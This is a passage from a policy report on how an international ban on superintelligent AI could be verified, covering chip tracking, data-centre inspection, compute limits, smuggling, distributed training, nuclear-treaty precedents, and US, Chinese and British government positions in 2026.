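New chips are the easiest to track, because so few factories can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

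Taiwan would need a special arrangement for inspecting its chip factories, because China does not recognise it as a state. Nuclear safeguards provide a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the IAEA inspects its nuclear plants under an agreement that also includes the United States. Inspectors would also need access to factories in mainland China, which has a growing chip industry.

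Inspectors could detect missing chips by checking a random sample of those on a register. If 1% of the chips were missing and inspectors asked to see 300, the chance that at least one of the 300 was missing would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, whether the register listed 100,000 chips or ten million.

Tracking chips reveals who buys them and how many, which is commercially sensitive, but it reveals nothing about anyone's AI models. Manufacturers already have most of the sales records, but no international body has the right to see them or to station people at the factories. A 1987 arms control treaty on medium-range missiles offers a precedent. It allowed American and Soviet inspectors to watch the gates of former missile plants for 13 years, and to weigh or sometimes x-ray the vehicles that left.

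A chip could also prove roughly where it is. A trusted computer at a known location sends it a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is no more than 150 kilometres from that computer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this check as not invasive. Nobody uses it to enforce export controls yet, but governments could introduce it with existing technology. Using it for export controls would be a good trial for a treaty, because the United States could start without China's agreement.

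### Finding the data centres

Millions of AI chips are already in use, and no inspector tracked them from the factory. Governments would have to order the chips' owners to declare them, then compare the declarations with sales records. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It had located only 15% of the chips in specific buildings, though it was looking only for the largest sites.

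Cloud companies could help by checking what their customers do with rented chips, much as banks check for money laundering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that this comparison is limited because a developer with its own chips has no cloud company to check it.

A register shows how much computing power a country has and where. Governments may worry about giving a rival a list of targets, though the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. A data centre's location is also much less sensitive than the models inside it.

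Governments can use satellites to check the register without anyone's permission or a view inside the buildings. A data centre with 10,000 H100-class chips draws about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which becomes heat. Removing that heat requires tall cooling towers or large water chillers, which are unusual for a building of only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of very large commercial buildings have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of other commercial buildings.

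The cooling equipment for a cluster of 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and a cluster of 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. Software that the researcher Joshua Clymer trained to spot data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below it. Four sites are weak evidence about where detection fails, and intelligence agencies may do better.

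Inspectors could also use electricity records to look for data centres, which run at a steady load, while most commercial buildings use less power at night. A steady 10-megawatt load would help inspectors choose which buildings to visit, but would not prove what is inside, because some cryptocurrency mines, metal smelters and paper mills also run steadily. Utilities already hold these records, which reveal little that companies regard as secret, but a foreign inspector would need the host country's cooperation to see them.

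### Inspectors on site

Inspectors inside a data centre can count chips, check serial numbers, seal equipment and install cameras. They can see whether anyone has added, removed or tampered with chips, and whether the chips are switched off, but they cannot tell by looking what a running chip is computing.

Governments could start verifying a ban soon, because they already do similar work at nuclear sites. The IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at sites around the world, and the American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. An AI inspectorate would have to recruit and train people who understand data centres, but it would need few new methods.

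The threat to secrets depends on what inspectors may read. For a medium-sized training run, the MIRI draft requires the developer to show the technical body all its code and give supervised access to its data. Inspectors may not remove storage devices, but the technical body must pass everything it learns to the United States and China. An American company would in effect be showing its methods to the Chinese government. Under the book's variant, the agency would share nothing about a declared run unless it found a violation. American companies would probably insist on a similar limit.

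Military and intelligence data centres are even harder to check. The MIRI draft would let them rely more on automatic monitoring and admit fewer foreign visitors. That would make the treaty easier to sign but relax the checks at the sites where a government could most easily cheat.

### Measuring what the chips compute

The simplest technical check is for inspectors to allow only slow connections between a data centre's chips. With 2025 methods, training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished one does, so the data centre's owner could still answer customers' questions with an existing model but would find it very hard to train a new one. Inspectors would learn almost nothing about the model, and the cables needed for this check already exist.

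Inspectors could attach monitoring devices to the chips. Network taps would copy a random sample of the data that passes between chips, and sensors would record power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals. Inspectors would then compare this information with the work the owner declared. If the chips use more power than that work should need, or the work takes suspiciously long, the owner is probably running undeclared work as well.

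A network tap copies the data that a company most wants to protect. Baker and colleagues suggest analysing this data on a small group of computers that both sides can guard. The inspecting government would supply and operate the machines, while the inspected country would control the room and everything that leaves it. Only a short answer, such as pass or fail, would get out. Each side would also have to examine the taps and sensors, which could hide equipment for spying or sabotage.

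Companies could build much of this from familiar parts, but nobody has shown that it would withstand a determined government. Research is moving quickly. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), presented at a leading machine-learning conference, proposes recording all the data that enters or leaves a cluster as raw evidence of what the cluster did. The method is not designed to find undeclared chips.

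Chips could also record what they are used for. Some already have secure boot, which prevents a chip from running unapproved system software, and confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed test without seeing each other's data. Together, these features could let a chip sign a certificate for each job, recording the model, code and data used. The UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential computing in a pilot safety test with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology group.

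On-chip checks would show the most about what a chip did, but they are the hardest to trust, partly because the chip's designer, manufacturer and owner may all be in the country under inspection. Existing security features have a poor record even against individuals. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and in 2024 Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of such technology. Governments have far more money and time than a student, so a treaty could not yet rely on these features alone.

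### Re-running samples of declared work

A developer saves copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors can pick a random stretch of training between two copies, rerun it on trusted machines and check whether they get roughly the same result. If they do not, the developer has probably lied about the code, the data or the model. As with missing chips, checking a small random sample can expose a large fraud.

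Baker and colleagues list two weaknesses in checking a developer's records by re-running the declared work. A developer might construct false records that pass the test, and researchers have not found a complete defence against this. Re-running also cannot show that the chips did nothing besides the declared work, so inspectors would still need to account for the rest of the chips' time, for example with power sensors.

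Re-running the training reveals more to inspectors than any other method, because they need the model, the training data and the code. They would have to run the test on the jointly guarded clusters. Researchers have worked out the basic technique, but the guarded clusters and the defences against false records are still at the research stage. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Oxford study includes cryptographic proofs that a model came from the declared training, but not re-running.

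### Interviews and whistleblowers

Monitoring devices cannot detect research that someone could do with pen and paper. Inspectors would have to rely mostly on monitoring researchers, which is practical because there are few experts. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. Inspectors could interview them, track their job changes and place auditors in organisations that used to do restricted research.

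*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also stresses that such experts are rare. It adds that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so chip monitoring would help enforce the research ban. But the paper expects AI systems to take over more of the research. A secret project would then need fewer people and have fewer potential witnesses.

Interviews and whistleblowers can expose any kind of violation, from a hidden data centre to a false declaration. Even a well-guarded state project needs builders, electricians and suppliers as well as researchers, and any of them could report it. The MIRI draft would ban retaliation, cancel confidentiality agreements that prevent reporting, and have parties offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

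These methods are ready to use, and the IAEA already interviews plant operators. Nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose loyal staff and threatened them. The draft lets a researcher's own government oversee interviews, to prevent misconduct by foreign interviewers. A frightened employee would be unlikely to confess in front of officials from that government, so the private reporting channels matter more.

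A witness may also reveal trade secrets or military plans unrelated to the treaty. Baker and colleagues therefore propose narrow reporting programmes that do not make the information public.

### What would a nuclear inspector look for?

The IAEA's safeguards are the best-developed system of this kind. Governments report how much nuclear material they have and where they move it. At each plant, inspectors start with the opening stock, add what has arrived, subtract what has left and compare the result with what they find. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched the material between visits.

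The agency designs these checks to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which is roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. The target time for detection depends on how long it would take to turn the material into a weapon. It is about a month if the material is nearly ready for use, three months if it is in spent fuel, and a year if it is natural or low-enriched uranium.

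For AI, the obvious quantity is the treaty's own limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, that is about 29,000 chip-days on an H100, which could mean 1,000 chips for 29 days or 29,000 chips for one day. Unlike diverted plutonium, a misused chip stays where inspectors expect to find it, so they would have to account for how the chips' time was used as well as for the chips themselves.

Inspectors would have less time to detect a violation at a larger cluster. Monthly visits might be enough for a site with fewer than 1,000 chips, but a company with 100,000 chips could reach the limit in less than a day, so that site would need continuous monitoring. The treaty's other procedures would also have to be faster. Under the MIRI draft, a government accused of misusing 10,000 chips would have five days to explain itself, but the chips could finish the run in three.

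Many existing models have passed 10²⁴ FLOP, so passing it would not in itself be a disaster. If danger began only at 10²⁷, a cluster of 100,000 chips would need almost ten months to reach it, and other governments would have time to act. If a better method made a much smaller run dangerous, they might have only hours. Nobody knows how much computing ASI would take, whereas physicists know roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs. Negotiators would therefore have to choose a threshold with a generous safety margin and expect to change it.

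The time countries have to respond to a secret AI project may also shrink while the treaty is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to study a pause in AI development. In the model, as the world's computing power grows during the pause, a secret project can catch up sooner with the most advanced AI from before the pause. The MIRI draft partly addresses this by letting the council cap the production of new chips.

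Nuclear safeguards are a poor model for inspecting the great powers. They apply in full to countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept only limited inspections. An ASI treaty, by contrast, would have to be strictest in the United States and China. The 1991 START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons is more encouraging, since the United States and Russia carried out hundreds of inspections of each other's sites in its first few years.

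### Cost and lead time

The most expensive option is to replace chips that inspectors cannot trust. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price, replacing all 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count would cost about $600 billion. That is a rough upper estimate, because older chips are cheaper and many would need only extra devices or slower cables.

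Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that secure monitoring features for chips would take two to five years to develop, with weaker versions available in months. The draft expresses hope that companies could then add them to existing chips in another one or two years, while waiting for new chips with built-in features might take four.

Until better monitoring technology is ready, the treaty would depend on inspectors, cameras, simple restrictions such as slow cables, and shutting down chips. The MIRI draft requires owners to switch off any chips that inspectors cannot adequately check. This makes a treaty possible sooner, but it puts much of the burden on companies with idle chips and customers who lose services. Those companies would have a strong reason to help develop better monitoring.

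Governments can pay for this work before they agree on a ban. Baker and colleagues recommend research funding, pilot projects and tests in which experts try to defeat the devices. MIRI's suggested path to a treaty also starts with verification research and a joint American and Chinese declaration on responsible AI. If governments waited until they had signed, they would have to rely on inspectors and switched-off chips for about three years, even on MIRI's more hopeful estimates.

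## What verification could miss

Lord Markham, a Conservative peer, thinks a ban on superintelligence would be harder to police than the spread of nuclear weapons. In a January 2026 speech to the House of Lords, recorded in Hansard (2026), he said that nuclear weapons take enriched uranium, huge plants and the resources of a state, and that other countries can see the work going on, yet North Korea still got them. He argued that superintelligent AI needs far fewer resources and is "much easier to hide", so North Korea or even al-Qaeda might build it undetected.

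Markham was objecting to a one-sided moratorium, but his argument also applies to a treaty. A government that can't tell whether others are complying may fear that it is the only one that has stopped. In the same debate, Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineering professor, said a moratorium would be unenforceable.

### Is AI easier to hide than a bomb?

Markham's comparison is backwards for AI as companies build it today. A centrifuge plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year needs only a few hundred kilowatts of electricity. The largest AI site of September 2024 had 100,000 H100 chips, which draw about 100 megawatts, and Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since. All the world's AI chips together draw tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's usage, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

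Outsiders can also study large sites without the owner's help. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the largest American site. Al-Qaeda could not build anything similar, and North Korea would struggle to get the chips.

This reply depends on how AI companies work now. If developers could build equally capable systems with a hundredth of the computing power, or spread the work across many small buildings, Markham would be closer to the truth.

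### A fixed limit gets weaker

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the computing needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, a limit that stays the same on paper allows, after *t* years, what would once have taken:

limit × *g*^*t*

The table applies this to the main limit in the MIRI draft treaty, 10²⁴ FLOP, using four published estimates of *g*. The last column shows how long until a developer could match today's 10²⁴-FLOP models with 10²² FLOP, the level below which the draft requires no report or permission.

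| Yearly gain (*g*) | What the 10²⁴ limit is worth after two years | FLOP needed by then to match a 10²⁴ model of today | Time until 10²² is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²² | 2.6 years |
| 16 | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 1.7 years |
| 60 | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 years |

If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls 16-fold each year, then in two years someone with 16 unmonitored H100s could match one of today's 10²⁴-FLOP models after about a week of training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that models trained at the compute limit will be more capable by the time a treaty takes effect, "potentially much more".

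The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 paper on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. That figure covers only pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text, so it leaves out most of the gains developers have since made by training models to reason.

The figure of 6 comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which puts 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of ability. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing, the researchers had to know how much ability extra computing adds when the method stays the same. They could measure this in only three families of Meta's Llama models. Depending on the family, the yearly gain from better methods could be a factor of anywhere from 1 (no gain) to 50.

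MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. It tracks the least computing any model has needed so far to reach each level of ability. The median trend is a 16-fold fall per year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement gives a 60-fold fall. The post's forecast for the next year is a 20-fold fall, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

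Measuring progress by the cheapest models counts a gain that a treaty might partly stop. A small model can learn from a larger one's answers, a technique known as distillation, and researchers usually leave the larger model's training out of the small model's total. Under a ban, nobody could lawfully train new, very large models for small ones to copy. Small models could still catch up with the best existing ones, but distillation would then add little more.

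Some improvements also work only at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a breakdown in which improvements that don't depend on scale raised efficiency only 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 9% a year. If progress under a treaty were that slow, the limit would weaken little in a decade.

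That would be a risky assumption for a treaty. The experiments behind the 88% figure used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated to 10²³. They also did not test better training data, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* considers a major source of recent gains. The article estimates the total gain at about 10 times a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50 times.

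For a ban on ASI, it matters whether greater efficiency helps developers reach new abilities or only lets them reproduce existing ones with less computing. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, examined 809 models and found that computing explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Well below the frontier, the computing major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest test score fell 50-fold in about two years. ASI would be far beyond the frontier, so this evidence is more reassuring about ASI than about the spread of today's models. But the data end in March 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that GPT-5 outperforms GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, although OpenAI probably trained it with less computing.

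The treaty's technical body could respond by lowering the limits. To cancel out two years of sixfold gains, it would have to cut the main limit to about 3 × 10²² FLOP. It would also have to lower the size limit for unmonitored clusters, which would bring many more universities and small firms under inspection. The draft's ban on research into better algorithms is meant to avoid the need for these cuts, so the training limit's effectiveness depends on how well governments enforce that ban.

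### Chips that nobody counted

Nobody has an exact count of the AI chips already sold. The total of about 20 million is an estimate based mostly on company accounts, analysts and news reports. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the high end of the range for a typical figure is about twice the low end. The computing power sold each quarter has also been rising about 2.5-fold a year, so the stock is growing fast.

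Large numbers of chips can be smuggled even when a powerful government is looking for them. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. The model allows for detection rates from 10% to 80%.

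The 660,000 chips are not all in one place. Traders have described selling a few hundred at a time, and one mentioned an order for 2,000. All 660,000 together could pass the 10²⁴ limit in about an hour, but 2,000 H100s would need only about two weeks.

Chips would be harder to hide under a treaty that China had joined. Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, so traders have had to evade only foreign authorities. A treaty would give Chinese police a reason to look for the chips and give inspectors the manufacturers' real sales records instead of outside estimates. Smuggling also leaves traces in trade records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

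Most AI chips are also easy to find, because five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's calculation. The danger is the rest, particularly any chips that the Chinese or American government kept off the register. Hidden chips eventually fail, and a government could not easily replace them if inspectors were watching the factories. But in the meantime, better algorithms would make each chip more useful.

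### Training across many small sites

Developers normally train a large model in one place because the chips have to exchange so much data. Since 2023, researchers have published methods that let distant groups of chips work on their own for longer and exchange much less.

In November 2024 Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), using machines on three continents. In March 2026 the Covenant-72B project reported a model with 72 billion parameters, trained over ordinary internet connections on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which gives about 6 × 10²² FLOP for INTELLECT-1 and 5 × 10²³ for Covenant-72B.

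Training Covenant-72B therefore took about half the compute allowed by the MIRI draft's main limit, without a large data centre. The largest training runs of 2025 took about a thousand times more, around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Both projects were public and trying to attract participants, so they are weak evidence of how well a secret network would work.

Training split across small, scattered clusters is a much bigger threat to a low compute limit than to a high one. With perfect coordination, five unmonitored clusters of 16 H100s could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in a year would take about 5,000 such clusters, with 80,000 chips and thousands of people who might reveal the project. Real networks also lose time to slow connections and broken machines. AI companies still pay for ever larger single sites, which they would have less reason to do if scattered training worked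 as well.

The best way to counter this threat is to count chips wherever they are, since a network of small sites needs at least as many chips as one large site.

### Getting more from existing models

Limits on training new models also miss much of what developers now do with existing ones. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as maths problems, and software rewards successful attempts. By its own figures, the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about $294,000 on chip time to turn its V3 model into R1, which reasons step by step. Training V3 had cost about $5.6 million. If the chips were equally productive at both stages, the extra training took roughly 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

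That is slightly above the 10²³ FLOP that the MIRI draft allows for further training of an existing model, so R1 would just have exceeded the limit. The same project a few years later might need less compute and stay under it. According to Epoch AI, the early reasoning models already amounted to about a tenfold gain in efficiency on science and maths tests.

Users can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it work for longer, without more training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that developers can make a model about ten times cheaper to run by spending ten to a hundred times more on training it. To the extent that this tradeoff works in reverse, a government with plenty of monitored chips could make up for some of the training that a treaty forbade, while inspectors would see only permitted use of an existing model.

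Governments cannot recall published models, because anyone may have kept a copy. A secret project could start from one of them, such as a DeepSeek model, and skip the most expensive stage of training. But other governments have the same models and can test what people might do with them, so a published model is less likely to surprise them than one from a secret laboratory. Running a model at great length also takes many chips, most of which the treaty would keep in registered buildings. The council could limit how much computing those chips do, but only by restricting the ordinary AI services that the treaty was supposed to preserve.

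### Research on small computers

The transformer shows how little computing an important discovery can take. Eight researchers described it in 2017 after training their largest version for three and a half days on eight chips. That training run used about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/500 of the amount that would require a report under the MIRI draft.

Small experiments can also show that an idea is promising. In the tests reported in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the transformer was already 6 times as efficient as the older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. A few people with an ordinary workstation could have noticed the trend.

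Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. A secret team might therefore collect promising methods for years without knowing which would work at large scale, until it risked a training run big enough for inspectors to detect. If the team had chosen methods that worked, that run might be the only warning inspectors got.

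Better data is even harder to police than better algorithms. Companies spend billions of dollars a year collecting, filtering and writing training data, and much of that work looks the same whether it is for a medical assistant or a general model. The number of people to watch is also rising. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts growth in the sector's research and engineering staff at about 23% a year, a rate that would double the staff in a little over three years.

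### Two programmes that inspectors missed

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and IAEA inspectors visited its main nuclear site, Tuwaitha, about twice a year. They checked the material Iraq had declared and found it all there. Iraqi scientists spent the 1980s working on a bomb in other buildings at the same site and elsewhere in the country.

Foreign intelligence agencies did not do much better. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the American target list included two Iraqi nuclear sites. After the war, inspectors with new powers from the UN Security Council found more than 20. The main enrichment plant, at Tarmiya, was large and needed a lot of electricity, but analysts had not recognised what it was for. It used electromagnets to separate uranium, a method the United States had abandoned after the Second World War and few people expected anyone to revive.

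Satellites may show a large building and its power supply, but somebody still has to guess its purpose and get permission to look inside. This weakens the argument that AI sites use too much power to hide. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a stronger model agreement that gives inspectors more access to places a government has not declared. Inspectors under an AI treaty would need similar powers from the start.

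The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, then greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme soon after signing. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that claimed to do civilian research.

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials voiced their suspicions the next year, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this believable. A government that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The West learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme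 in 1992.

Whistleblowers exposed the Soviet programme, but only after more than 15 years. A ban on ASI would probably need to detect violations sooner. The MIRI draft also has a version of the convention's worst flaw, because the United States and China could each veto a short-notice inspection on its own territory.

### How much detection is enough?

No arms control treaty has guaranteed that inspectors would catch every violation. Paul Nitze, who advised President Reagan on arms control, told the Senate in 1988 that verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side its benefit. By this standard, verification of a ban on superintelligent AI could fail to account for a few chips and still be effective, but it would have to detect a prohibited project early enough for governments to stop it.

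The chance of discovery also has to be high enough to deter. Suppose that a government would gain *G* from cheating successfully and lose *L* if others caught it in time. Cheating does not pay if the chance of being caught is greater than:

*G* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

If a government would gain as much from cheating undetected as it would lose from being caught, a 50% chance of discovery is enough to deter it. If the gain is nine times the loss, the chance has to exceed 90%, and if the gain is 99 times the loss, it has to exceed 99%. Few inspectorates could promise a detection rate that high. A government that expects ASI to give it lasting military dominance would see the gain as very large, so better sensors alone might never deter it.

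Verification must also uncover a secret project early enough for governments to stop it. Suppose inspectors, spies and whistleblowers together have a 10% chance each month of discovering a project, and other governments then need three months to stop it. A two-year project would have to be discovered in its first 21 months, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.9²¹, or about 89%. The chance falls to 61% for a one-year project, 27% for a six-month project and zero for a three-month project.

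These percentages are invented, but they show why the five difficulties make each other worse. Better algorithms, hidden chips and published models all shorten a secret project, so the same inspectors catch fewer of them. Inspectors do have more time than the final training run, because a project begins when somebody starts gathering chips and staff. Iraq's bomb programme had run for most of a decade without producing a weapon when the war exposed it.

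Negotiators can therefore improve their chances by making cheating slower as well as easier to spot. Lower limits, fewer unregistered chips and a ban on publishing powerful new models would all mean that a cheat has to work in secret for longer. Agreeing on penalties in advance would save some of the three months.

They could also try to reduce what a government expects to gain by cheating. Fairly modest inspections might deter a government that shared Sobel's view that nobody could control ASI, but even a 90% chance of discovery might not deter one that expected to stay in control.

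## Where governments stand and whether a duty would help

A ban on ASI would have to include the United States and China, because their companies build the most advanced AI. Neither government has proposed one. But their officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and they agreed on a new dialogue in September 2026. President Trump's tone also changed a good deal between September and November.

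### Trump's guardrails

On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he refused to stifle a technology he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution, and said the Department of Justice would watch it closely. Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address* reports that he also compared people who fear AI with people who warn about global warming. At home, his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, according to The Standard.

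In the same speech, Trump announced that American government documents would say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The official term now covers every kind of AI, including ordinary chatbots, so an American agreement on "super intelligence" might not concern ASI as the bills define it.

Later that week Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would use it to share methods of testing advanced models before release and try to avoid misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*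 (2026).

Trump and Xi took up the subject again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", and he counted this among the trip's main achievements (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement is much broader than the one Xi reached with President Biden in 2024, which was that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer, because nobody has defined a major operation. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

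Trump went further on 20 November, telling reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI because super intelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) described this as a new position for him, but found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

The promise of guardrails is broadly consistent with Trump's speech at the United Nations, because he rejected international supervision there and a deal between two presidents involves none. But testing, incident reports and human control of weapons are all based on the assumption that both countries will go on building more capable AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

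Even the incident channel will take work to set up. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA for its article *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September summit might already have achieved close to the most that relations allowed. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

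### China's terms

Chinese officials talk about governing AI more readily than Trump does, but they have not publicly accepted a limit on how capable it may become. In July Xi said no single country should dominate AI and called for cooperation. He has also proposed a governance framework among developing countries and promoted China as a leader in open-source AI, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Open-source development would be hard to reconcile with a treaty that restricted the publication of powerful models.

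In September, Beijing reacted with hostility to an essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, calling for a slowdown. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, and that all parties should promote "open and inclusive" development. The state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". China had some reason to be suspicious, because Amodei also wanted to keep restricting its chip supply so that the United States would stay ahead.

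A proposal that froze American companies in the lead would probably get the same answer. One that bound both countries equally might do better, since Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that they should ensure "AI remains under human control", according to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). A British minister who believed nobody could control ASI could argue that Xi's principle already rules it out. Chinese officials could reply that they expect to keep control, in which case the principle would allow them to build it.

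### Companies that would slow down together

Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who run xAI and OpenAI, said they agreed with Amodei's call. Later in September, Altman and Amodei went to the United Nations to ask for oversight of AI, according to *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said in January that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it.

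Hassabis risks little by saying this while nobody expects the condition to be met. Amodei has asked for slower progress, which is much less than a ban, and he accepts that a global slowdown would need China to take part. Still, governments could find out how serious the companies are by asking them to state in writing which rivals would have to stop and what proof they would accept. Britain could start with DeepMind, which is based in London. A government would also have to approve any joint slowdown, because competitors who agree among themselves to hold back products may break competition law.

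### Why ministers reject the British bill

The British government says that Sobel's bill is not the right approach. Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, gave its fullest explanation in reply to a House of Lords debate on 29 January 2026, when Keir Starmer was still prime minister. According to Hansard, she said existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, because they understand their own sectors. She thought nobody could be sure how AI would develop over the next five, ten or 20 years. She also said cooperation with AI companies had let the government's AI Security Institute test more than 30 models, and argued that Britain's security depended on staying competitive.

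Most of these are reasons against a new regulator at home. A government could leave AI in hospitals to the medicines regulator and still propose a treaty on ASI. Competitiveness is a good objection to a Britain-only ban, but a worldwide ban would stop Britain's competitors too. Lloyd did not say whether ministers would propose a moratorium, which was the question put to her in the debate.

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. More than a year later, a supporter of a ban complained in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that the government had still not introduced a bill. According to Mondaq, the Labour MP Darren Jones has since written to the prime minister and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to urge United Nations intervention over superintelligence.

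In their letter of 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham directly for a treaty. Stan reported that the signatories ranged from John McDonnell, on the left of the Labour Party, to the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith, and included Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland. That is a respectable number for a new cause, but only about one in 20 members of the two Houses.

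The letter's two routes to a treaty, Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and a coalition of willing states, could conflict. The G20 decides by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep a ban out of its final statement, whereas a coalition could start without them. The chair controls much of the G20's agenda, and Burnham could put ASI on it. So far he has offered only the Manchester Compact, which would not ban ASI.

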